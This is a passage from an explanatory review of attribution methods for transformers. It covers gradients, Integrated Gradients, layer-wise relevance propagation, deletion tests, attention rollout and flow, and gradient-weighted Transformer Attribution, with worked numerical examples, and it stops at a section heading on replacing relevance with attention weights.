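# Attribution methods for transformers and what they miss in feed-forward and other non-attention components

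## How a transformer computes an output, and what an attribution measures

A transformer is a neural network that makes a prediction from a sequence of items, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It is now the standard architecture behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

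Attribution methods score how much each part of the input, or each part of the network, contributed to a particular output. Researchers use them to find out why a classifier mislabelled an image, or why a language model chose one word over another. A widely used family of these methods computes its scores from attention, which carries information between positions in the sequence. But a transformer also contains feed-forward networks, normalization steps and other parts that these scores account for only partly or not at all. How much that omission matters depends on what those parts do, which is easiest to see by following an input through a single layer.

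### One layer, step by step

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or word pieces in text and small square patches in an image. In a language model, a learned table called the embedding matrix then maps each token to a vector of $d$ numbers, with $d = 512$ in the original model. Attention by itself does not account for word order, so Vaswani and colleagues gave each position its own vector and added it to the token's embedding. The model then holds one vector per position, and every layer updates all of these vectors.

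Let $x_i$ be the vector at position $i$ as it enters a layer. Inside an attention head, three learned matrices turn it into a query $q_i = x_iW_Q$, a key $k_i = x_iW_K$ and a value $v_i = x_iW_V$. The head takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$, divides by the square root of the key's width $d_k$, and applies the softmax function, which converts a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one:

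$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

If the scaled dot products for three positions are 2, 1 and 0, the shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each share $\alpha_{ij}$ is an attention weight, and a head's attention map is the matrix of all its attention weights.

The head next averages the values using these weights, and an output projection $W_O$ maps the result back to width $d$. A layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the original model, each with vectors of 64 numbers. Vaswani and colleagues described the heads' results as joined end to end and then multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results. With constant terms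 (biases) left out, attention therefore adds up to

$$\mathrm{ATTN}(x_i) = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, x_j W^h_V W^h_O .$$

Position $j$ contributes its value vector to position $i$, scaled by the attention weight and transformed by the output projection. A position with a large weight therefore contributes almost nothing if its value is near zero.

Two simple operations surround attention. The residual connection adds the input $x_i$ back to the output, so that the layer modifies a vector instead of replacing it. Layer normalization rescales a vector $z$ using its own mean $m(z)$ and standard deviation $s(z)$, followed by a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

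$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \frac{z - m(z)}{s(z)} \odot \gamma + \beta .$$

Then comes the feed-forward network (FFN), which some papers call the MLP. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each number, and shrinks the result back to width $d$:

$$\mathrm{FF}(z) = g(zW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2 .$$

In the original model, the inner width is 2,048, four times the outer width, and $g$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Later models often use smoother functions such as GELU. Some recent decoders use a gated version, which multiplies two expanded vectors. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses this form in its layer equations.

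A second residual connection and a second normalization complete the layer. Their order varies between models. The original transformer and BERT, a widely studied text encoder, normalize after each addition (post-norm):

$$a_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i + \mathrm{ATTN}(x_i)), \qquad y_i = \mathrm{LN}(a_i + \mathrm{FF}(a_i)).$$

GPT-2 and most later language models normalize the input to each block and leave the addition itself alone (pre-norm):

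$$a_i = x_i + \mathrm{ATTN}(\mathrm{LN}(x_i)), \qquad y_i = a_i + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}(a_i)).$$

In the pre-norm layout, the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. A language model takes the final vector at the last position, usually normalizes it once more, and computes its dot product with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each dot product is a raw score called a logit, and a softmax over all the logits gives the probabilities of the next token. A classifier works similarly, with one logit per class.

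### What moves between positions, and what stays put

Only attention carries information from one position to another, and it does so only in the weighted average over $j$. Elhage and colleagues separate the attention map, which acts across positions, from the value and output matrices, which act on each position's vector by itself. Residual connections, normalization and feed-forward networks also work on one position at a time.

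This makes the attention map a natural place to look for the influence of tokens on one another, but the other components also matter when scoring tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. By the time a vector reaches the feed-forward network, attention has already mixed several tokens into it, and a nonlinear function can strengthen one token's share of the mixture and suppress another's. Suppose a position's vector is $(3, 1)$, where the 3 came from token A and the 1 from token B. If the feed-forward network's inner units respond only to the second number, its output will depend on B alone, even though A contributed more to the input, and the layer's attention weights will not reflect this change.

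Feed-forward networks also hold two thirds of the parameters in each layer, according to the count in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Attention has four $d \times d$ matrices, for queries, keys, values and output, which gives $4d^2$ parameters. The feed-forward network has two $d \times 4d$ matrices, which gives $8d^2$. For $d = 512$, these are roughly 1 million and 2.1 million parameters. Kobayashi and colleagues give the same fraction for BERT and the GPT series. The fraction applies to dense models, in which every parameter takes part in every prediction, and excludes the embedding matrix, which can be a sizeable part of a small model.

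Parameter share is a poor measure of influence on any one prediction, of course. Geva and colleagues offered more direct evidence that these blocks respond to content. They rewrote the feed-forward formula as a sum over its inner units,

$$\mathrm{FF}(z) = \sum_m g(z \cdot k_m)\, v_m ,$$

in which each unit has a fixed vector $k_m$ that determines when it activates and a fixed vector $v_m$ that it adds to the output. (Geva and colleagues call these keys and values too, but they are learned constants, whereas attention computes its keys and values afresh from each input.) From a 16-layer language model they sampled 160 of the 65,536 units and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each unit most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every unit. One unit in layer 13, for instance, responded to text ending in a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

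### Encoders, decoders and both together

Transformers come in three arrangements that differ in which positions attention can connect. In an encoder-only model such as BERT, every position can attend to every other. These models suit classification, and image classifiers that divide an image into patches are usually encoder-only.

A decoder-only model such as GPT-2 generates text from left to right. It sets the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights zero. Each position can therefore attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the attention map is triangular and a token cannot contribute to any prediction made before it appeared.

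The original transformer, a translation model, has an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation one token at a time. Besides self-attention, each decoder layer has a cross-attention step, whose queries come from the decoder and whose keys and values come from the encoder's output. An attribution for a translated word therefore scores the tokens of both the source sentence and the translation so far. Influence from the source passes through three kinds of attention map: encoder self-attention, cross-attention and decoder self-attention.

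### Tokens or components

Token attribution scores how much each input token mattered to the model's output, and component attribution does the same for each internal part, such as an attention head or a feed-forward network. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) put both in one framework in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Given a model $f$ and an input $x$, a token method (they say "feature") produces a score $\phi_i(x)$ for each input feature $x_i$, and a component method produces a score $\gamma_k(x)$ for each component $c_k$. They argue that the techniques are largely shared, since researchers can perturb, differentiate or linearly approximate a model with respect to its inputs or its internals.

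Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, gives the example of a model that wrongly continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". A high token score for "cabinets" would suggest that the model had matched the verb to the wrong noun. A component score could instead identify a head that carried the plural from "cabinets" to the last position, or a feed-forward network that raised the logit for "are". Neither score alone would show both which word caused the mistake and which component to examine.

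A token affects the output only through the model's components, so token scores depend on how the attribution method handles those components. A method can leave some of them out and still produce a heatmap with one score per token, so readers can't tell from the heatmap alone whether the calculation included the feed-forward networks.

Computing an attribution also requires choosing the quantity to explain, which may be a logit, a probability or a difference between two logits. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied grammatical agreement by explaining the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. This choice is sensible because a token that raises the logits of "is" and "are" equally does little to explain why the model preferred one of them.

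### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output changes as one input number changes slightly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ to illustrate disagreements between methods. At the point $(2, 3)$, its output is 6 and its gradient is $(3, 2)$. A token is a vector of numbers, so its gradient is also a vector. Arras and colleagues reduce this vector to one score by taking its length under one of two standard measures.

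Gradient×Input multiplies each gradient by the input value. For a token $t$ with embedding $x_t$, that means a dot product:

$$R_t = x_t \cdot \nabla_{x_t} f .$$

In the example, the scores are $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$, which add up to 12, twice the output. For a linear function with no constant term, the scores would add up to the output, but a transformer is far from linear.

A more troublesome failure occurs where a function goes flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so Gradient and Gradient×Input both assign the input zero attribution, although raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

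Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, requires a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information: a black image, say, or a zero embedding. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

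For the flat function, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average gradient of ½ times the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which matches the rise in the output. For $x_1x_2$ at $(2, 3)$ with a baseline of zero, each input gets a score of 3, and the scores sum to 6.

The sums match because of a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

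The proof uses the chain rule. The rate at which $f$ changes along the path is the sum, over all inputs, of the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to each input times $x_i - x'_i$. Integrating this rate along the path gives the total change in $f$, and exchanging the sum and the integral splits that total into one score per input.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. If the baseline in the product example is $(2, 0)$ instead of $(0, 0)$, only the second input changes along the path, so it gets all 6 units of credit. Sarpong and Commey would call both answers correct because each compares the same input with a different alternative. Choosing a baseline is awkward for text. Bau Lab lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens and average embeddings as candidates, and warns that the scores can change dramatically between them. The method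 also requires more computation than a single gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues report using between 20 and 300 gradient calls per explanation.

### Conserving a total from layer to layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and works backward. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed it for image classifiers. The output's relevance is the score $f(x)$ itself, and each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs so that the total stays the same:

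$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R^{(l+1)}_k = \sum_i R^{(l)}_i = \dots = \sum_i R^{(1)}_i .$$

This is the conservation principle. It resembles completeness, but it holds at every layer as well as at the input. Bach and colleagues' basic rule divides the relevance $R_k$ of a unit $k$ in proportion to what each input $i$ supplied, that is, its activation $a_i$ times the connecting weight $w_{ik}$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} .$$

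If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, those inputs receive relevance 4 and 2. If they contributed 3 and −1, they receive 9 and −3, which still add up to 6. The scores can grow very large when contributions nearly cancel, so practical versions add a small number to the denominator.

Conservation does not guarantee that an attribution is correct, as Bach and colleagues show with a linear classifier. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1, for an output of 2. Dividing the 2 according to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives 1.5 and 0.5. This conserves the total but gives a positive score to the second input, which lowered the output. The proportional rule gives 3 and −1. Judging an LRP method therefore requires examining its rules, and a transformer needs additional ones for softmax, for products of attention weights and values, and for normalization. Arras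 and colleagues also note that the token scores sum exactly to the logit only if all the model's biases are zero, since otherwise the biases absorb part of the relevance.

Another objection, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is that LRP may explain the same prediction differently for two networks that compute the same function by different internal steps. Integrated Gradients never does this. The objection matters when the question concerns only inputs and outputs, but an explanation of how a particular network reached its answer should depend partly on its internal steps. Arras and colleagues observe that gradients are also limited, because they identify where a slight change would alter the logit but don't account for the logit's actual value.

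### Testing a ranking by removing tokens

Completeness and conservation are properties of the arithmetic, so an attribution can satisfy both without being faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the model relied on. Researchers usually check faithfulness with a perturbation test. Bach and colleagues used an early form on pixels, and later researchers extended it to words and tokens.

The test begins by ranking the tokens by score. The experimenter then removes them one at a time, or replaces them with a neutral mask, and runs the model again after each step while recording its output for the original prediction. If the most important tokens go first, a good ranking makes the output collapse early. If the least important go first, a good ranking keeps the output nearly unchanged until only a few tokens remain. Suppose a classifier assigns a four-token sentence a probability of 0.90 for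 its predicted class:

| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Least important first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

The average stands in for the area under the curve, which papers commonly report. A low area is good when the most important tokens are deleted first, and a high area is good when the least important are deleted first. These invented figures would describe a useful ranking if deleting tokens in random order gave a value in between. Without that comparison, the figures mean little, because some models change their answer after almost any deletion and others hardly react.

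Several tests with other names measure nearly the same things. The top row is a deletion curve. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the most important tokens first, so with the same mask it is the bottom row in reverse. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing only the top-ranked tokens, here $0.90 - 0.40 = 0.50$ for the first token, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top-ranked tokens remain, here $0.90 - 0.70 = 0.20$, and lower is better.

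The main advantage of the test is that it needs no human judgment about which words ought to matter. A heatmap can match a reader's expectations and still misdescribe the model. The main difficulty is that a sentence with missing words is unlike the text the model was trained on, so some of the drop may come from the unusual input rather than from the loss of those particular words.

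## From attention weights to attention rollout (2019 to 2020)

Attention weights seemed to offer ready-made scores of token importance well before transformers became common. They sum to one across the tokens, and the model already computes them, so a heatmap needs no extra attribution step. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) quotes a 2016 paper that called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

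Most of these models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. A single attention layer took a weighted average of the network's vectors, and a classifier turned that average into a prediction. Because attention was so close to the output, a large weight on a word seemed good evidence that the model had relied on it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

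Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the predictions. They tested both ideas on ten datasets covering text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions.

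Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between attention weights and gradients, τ averaged about 0.35 on short movie-review sentences, 0.44 on longer reviews and only 0.07 for one class of newsgroup posts. Agreement with leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when one word is removed, was similarly weak. But when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, τ with gradients rose to about 0.6 on the short reviews and at least 0.75 on the newsgroup posts. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because a recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words into the vector at each position, so the attention weight on a position also reflects those neighbours.

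Next they changed the weights while keeping the other vectors fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely moved the prediction, even when one word had most of the attention. They also used optimization to search for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the originals, that moved a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. They found such alternatives for many examples in every dataset. The clearest exception was hospital notes that the model labelled as diabetic, where a few words probably determined the prediction.

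Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They checked only whether the weights correctly ranked the attention layer's own inputs by importance, ignoring any mixing before that layer. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest and reran the classifier. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, into five or ten classes. In recurrent models that attended first to words and then to sentences, setting the largest sentence weight to zero changed the decision in only 9 to 14 percent of documents.

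They then erased weights one at a time, in different orders, until the decision changed. Ordering by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight usually took fewer erasures than ordering by the weights themselves. For every model that mixed information between words, the documents where the gradient order took fewer erasures outnumbered those where it took more by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by the product of each gradient and its attention weight often did slightly better than ordering by the gradient alone. Later researchers built gradient-weighted attention around the same product.

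Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding of weak correlations but objected to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each example, and no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested LSTM classifiers, first by fixing all the attention weights at equal values. On news articles, this lowered the F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped both news datasets because a model that does not need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. They also retrained the models from different random starting points and found that attention to some kinds of example varied considerably even without an adversary.

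They then trained complete adversarial models to copy the original predictions while attending differently. This worked on all four remaining datasets, though the attention weights changed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. They also used each set of weights to guide a simple network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversary's. The original weights therefore held useful information about individual words that the adversary's lacked. On one dataset, hospital notes about anemia, the original and adversarial weights worked equally well.

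The results conflict less than the titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, and concluded that their own adversarial models are a reason for caution for anyone seeking a single faithful explanation in attention. They argued that attention weights are informative, which is compatible with Serrano and Smith's finding that the weights often rank inputs badly.

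None of the three papers tested a transformer. Jain and Wallace also tested the scaled dot-product formula that transformers use and got comparable results, but in a single attention layer on top of another encoder. Serrano and Smith listed multi-head attention and self-attention among the designs they had not examined. The papers' numbers therefore do not apply to transformers, but the concern about mixing still does, because a transformer mixes tokens again in every layer.

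### Rollout: multiplying the maps

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect of this mixing directly. They trained a six-layer transformer encoder to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. The model made this prediction from a special classification token and was 96 percent accurate. To get reference scores, they replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They called this procedure blank-out.

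The classification token's raw attention weights had a rank correlation with the blank-out scores of 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. Attention in the upper layers was nearly uniform, probably because each vector there already combined information from many words. An attention map from an upper layer shows which positions the model drew on, but not which words the information at those positions came from.

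Rollout traces the mixture back to the input. It follows from the equation for a transformer layer after some drastic simplifications: drop the value and output matrices, the normalization and the feed-forward network, and replace the heads with their average attention map $\bar{A}$. What remains is $x_i + \sum_j \bar{A}_{ij}x_j$, or $(I + \bar{A})X$ for all positions together, where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection. Each row of $I + \bar{A}$ sums to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it and then multiply the layers together, with later layers on the left:

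$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}I + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(l)}, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)} .$$

Entry $R_{ij}$ is the score of input token $j$ for final position $i$. For a classifier, the explanation is the row for the classification token.

Suppose the input is a classification token followed by "great" and "film", and the two layers have these average attention maps:

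$$\bar{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar{A}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the second layer, the classification token gives "film" three times as much attention as "great". Adding the identity and halving gives

$$\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.60 & 0.30 & 0.10 \\ 0.05 & 0.90 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.40 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

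and their product is

$$R = \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.380 & 0.390 & 0.230 \\ 0.105 & 0.790 & 0.105 \\ 0.105 & 0.440 & 0.455 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row reverses the ranking of the two words, with "great" scoring 0.39 and "film" 0.23. The score for "great" sums the contributions of its three paths to the classification token. The path through the classification token's own position contributes $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$, the one through the "great" position contributes $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, and the one through the "film" position contributes $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$. Much of what the second layer took from the "film" position had come from "great" in the first layer.

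By convention, rollout gives equal weight to attention and the residual connection. If the residual connection supplied nine tenths of a vector in some layer, rollout would still assign it half the weight.

### Attention flow: a network of pipes

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, uses the same adjusted maps but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. A token's score is the maximum flow between its input position and the output position, where no pipe carries more than its capacity and whatever enters an intermediate position also leaves it. The narrowest pipe therefore limits the flow along each path, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path.

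In the example, the three paths from "great" can carry 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.70. Those from "film" can carry 0.1, 0.05 and 0.3, for a total of 0.45. Addition works here because paths to the same token share no pipes in a two-layer network. In deeper networks, paths do share pipes, so the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm. Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity as $O(Ln^2)$ for rollout and $O(L^2n^4)$ for flow, where $L$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. Doubling the input length multiplies the computation by about 4 for rollout and about 16 for flow.

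These are the rank correlations for the final layer in their tests:

| Model and reference score | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, blank-out | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Both methods did much better than raw attention on the verb task, where one noun usually determines the answer. The sentiment model was DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that is closer to what people use in practice. On that model, the scores from all three methods were almost unrelated to the gradients. Abnar and Zuidema urged caution because the methods rely on many simplifying assumptions. They also warned that in a decoder, where more positions can attend to early tokens, both methods are biased towards the start of the text unless the user corrects for this.

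Flow has had fewer successors, perhaps because it takes a lot of computation. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) extended it to encoder-decoder models and proved that its scores are Shapley values, which divide a total among players according to what each adds to every possible group. The proof defines a group's worth as the sum of its members' separate flows, so each member's Shapley value is its own flow, whether or not the flows describe the model. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) keeps the maximum-flow calculation but sets the capacities from what it calls an information tensor, which has one token-by-token matrix per layer.

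### Three objections to rollout

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, raised the objections that shaped later work. (They write rollout with $I + \bar{A}$ and no halving, which multiplies every score by the same constant and leaves the ranking alone.)

Their first complaint is that rollout gives the same map for every class. If a photograph contains a dog and a cat, the "dog" and "cat" logits get identical maps because the formula uses neither logit. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) traces this to the classification head, which rollout leaves out. Replacing the trained head with a random one would not change the map.

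Rollout also doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, because attention weights and their products are never negative. In a review that says "great film, badly acted", the word "badly" may lower the logit for a positive verdict and still receive a high score. If a token raises a logit by 0.3 along one path and lowers it by 0.3 along another, the two contributions cancel in the model, but both paths increase the token's rollout score.

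Finally, rollout uses only the attention weights. Chefer and colleagues called it myopic to reduce a head to its queries and keys while ignoring its values and all the other layers. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) repeat the criticism that rollout ignores feed-forward networks and the magnitudes of the values, which several later methods measure. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes rollout as a simplified model that keeps only attention and the residual connections.

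This last objection largely explains the other two. Whether a token's information raises or lowers a particular logit depends on the value and output matrices, the feed-forward networks and the output head, and rollout leaves out all of them. Chefer and colleagues' remedy used gradients to bring in some of the missing information.

### Rollout in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use rollout widely, though more often to visualize attention than as a faithful attribution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches it as a standard visualization, with the same equal split. Researchers also still use raw attention. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument and treats a model's attention to the sentences of a court case as a partial explanation. It checks this explanation by removing the sentences with the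 highest weights.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, found that rollout's rows also tend to become alike in deep models, because each layer replaces every row with a weighted average of rows from the layers below. This makes it harder to tell the rows apart. They measured the effect with the Dobrushin coefficient, half the largest total difference between any two rows, which is 1 when two rows have nothing in common and 0 when all the rows are identical. In the example above, it falls from 0.6 after one layer to 0.4 after two.

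Biccari and colleagues trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 blood and clinical measurements. The coefficient, computed on rollout matrices averaged over the test data, fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0000015 with 20, while predictive accuracy hardly changed. In the deepest model, rollout gave each input almost the same score regardless of which position it was meant to explain. The scores still varied between measurements, much more than in untrained models. The top six measurements overlapped with those from a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values, but the rank correlation across all 72 was close to zero. Biccari and colleagues therefore call rollout a diagnostic of how attention spreads, not a faithful attribution of the whole model.

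In image models, rollout can still find relevant regions. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, applied it to a small vision transformer that classified defects on semiconductor wafers. The area under rollout's deletion curve was 0.211, where lower is better. Three other networks, explained with the gradient-based method Grad-CAM, scored between 0.432 and 0.525. However, both the model and the explanation method differed in that comparison, and the ranking reversed when Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero. RISE, which records how a network's output changes under thousands of random masks without using its internals, scored about 0.1 on all four networks.

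Rollout has also become a training target. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) fine-tunes vision transformers so that their rollout maps resemble human attention, using rollout instead of last-layer attention because rollout follows information through every layer. Rollout's omissions matter more here, because training can bring the map closer to where people look without ensuring that the value vectors and feed-forward networks rely on the same parts of the image.

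## Weighting attention by gradients (2021 to 2026)

Along with their objections to rollout, Chefer and colleagues presented a replacement, now often called Transformer Attribution, at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. Like rollout, it builds one matrix per layer, adds an identity matrix for the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers. Rollout builds each layer's matrix from the plain average of the attention maps, whereas Transformer Attribution uses relevance, which comes from a modified form of LRP, and the gradient of the class score, both of which depend on the class being explained.

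### Passing relevance down to the attention maps

The calculation starts at the output, with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other class. A user can choose a class other than the predicted one, for example to look for evidence of a dog in a photograph that the model labelled "cat". Relevance then passes backward through the output head, the normalization steps, the feed-forward networks and the attention blocks.

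LRP as Chefer and colleagues describe it assumes ReLU activations, which are never negative. Transformers often use GELU, which can produce negative values. For layers with learned weights, Chefer and colleagues therefore pass relevance only along connections whose contribution is not negative:

$$R_j = \sum_{k:\;x_j w_{jk} \ge 0} \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j':\;x_{j'} w_{j'k} \ge 0} x_{j'} w_{j'k}}\; R_k .$$

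Here $x_j$ is the activation of input $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is its weight into unit $k$. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, the basic LRP rule gives them 9 and −3, and the positive-only rule gives them 6 and 0. Both rules preserve the total, and the positive-only rule keeps the scores from exploding, but it gives no negative score to the input that lowered the unit's value.

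A transformer also contains operations that combine two computed quantities, with no learned weights involved. The residual connection adds a block's output to its input, and attention multiplies its weights by the values. Both quantities need a share of the relevance. The general rule gives an input $u$ of an operation with output $z$ the relevance

$$R_u = u\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial u}\,\frac{R_z}{z},$$

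summed over all the outputs that $u$ affects.

For addition, this rule conserves the total but can produce huge scores. If the residual connection supplies 101 and the block supplies −100, the sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 101 and −100.

Multiplying attention weights by values breaks the conservation of relevance. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, giving an output of 2 with relevance 1. The rule assigns $0.5 \times 4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$ to the weight and the same to the value, because the output depends entirely on each of them, so the total relevance doubles. Chefer and colleagues proved that the same doubling occurs for whole matrices.

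They corrected both problems with one normalization. Let $S$ be the relevance arriving at the operation, and let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the sums that the general rule gives to its two inputs. They multiply every score belonging to $u$ by

$$\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|}\cdot\frac{S}{S_u}$$

and treat $v$ in the same way. The two sums then add up to $S$, and neither falls outside the range from 0 to $S$.

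In the multiplication example, the weight and the value now get 0.5 each. The two inputs to a matrix product always receive equal total relevance, so the split between attention weights and values is always half and half. In the addition example, 101 and −100 become about 0.502 and 0.498. These numbers are stable, but the block receives positive relevance even though it lowered the sum, a flaw that Bach and colleagues demonstrated with a linear classifier.

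### From relevance to a token map

Every attention weight in every head now has a relevance score. Chefer and colleagues multiply each score by the gradient of the class score $y_t$ with respect to that attention weight, set negative products to zero, and average over the $H$ heads:

$$M^{(l)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left(\nabla A^{(l)}_h \odot R^{(l)}_h\right)^+, \qquad C = \left(I + M^{(L)}\right)\cdots\left(I + M^{(1)}\right).$$

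The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the superscript $+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. For a classifier, the explanation is the classification token's row of $C$, without the entries for special tokens. For an image model, the method arranges these scores in the grid of patches and smoothly enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

The feed-forward networks affect the final map only indirectly. Relevance and gradients both pass back through them, so the networks can change an attention weight's score, but the map uses relevance only at the attention weights. Each layer contributes only the identity matrix and $M$ to the product $C$, so a feed-forward network that suppresses one token's share of a vector has no factor of its own. LRP normally carries relevance all the way to the input and reports it there, but Transformer Attribution does not use those input scores.

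The gradient seems to account for most of the method's ability to distinguish one class from another. When Chefer and colleagues explained the correct class instead of the predicted one, the test scores for ordinary LRP barely changed. In photographs with two objects, only Transformer Attribution and Grad-CAM produced noticeably different maps for the two classes. Transformer Attribution also showed that, in a film review where BERT's tokenizer had split "joyless" into "joy" and "less", the two pieces supported opposite classifications.

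### Replacing relevance with the attention weight

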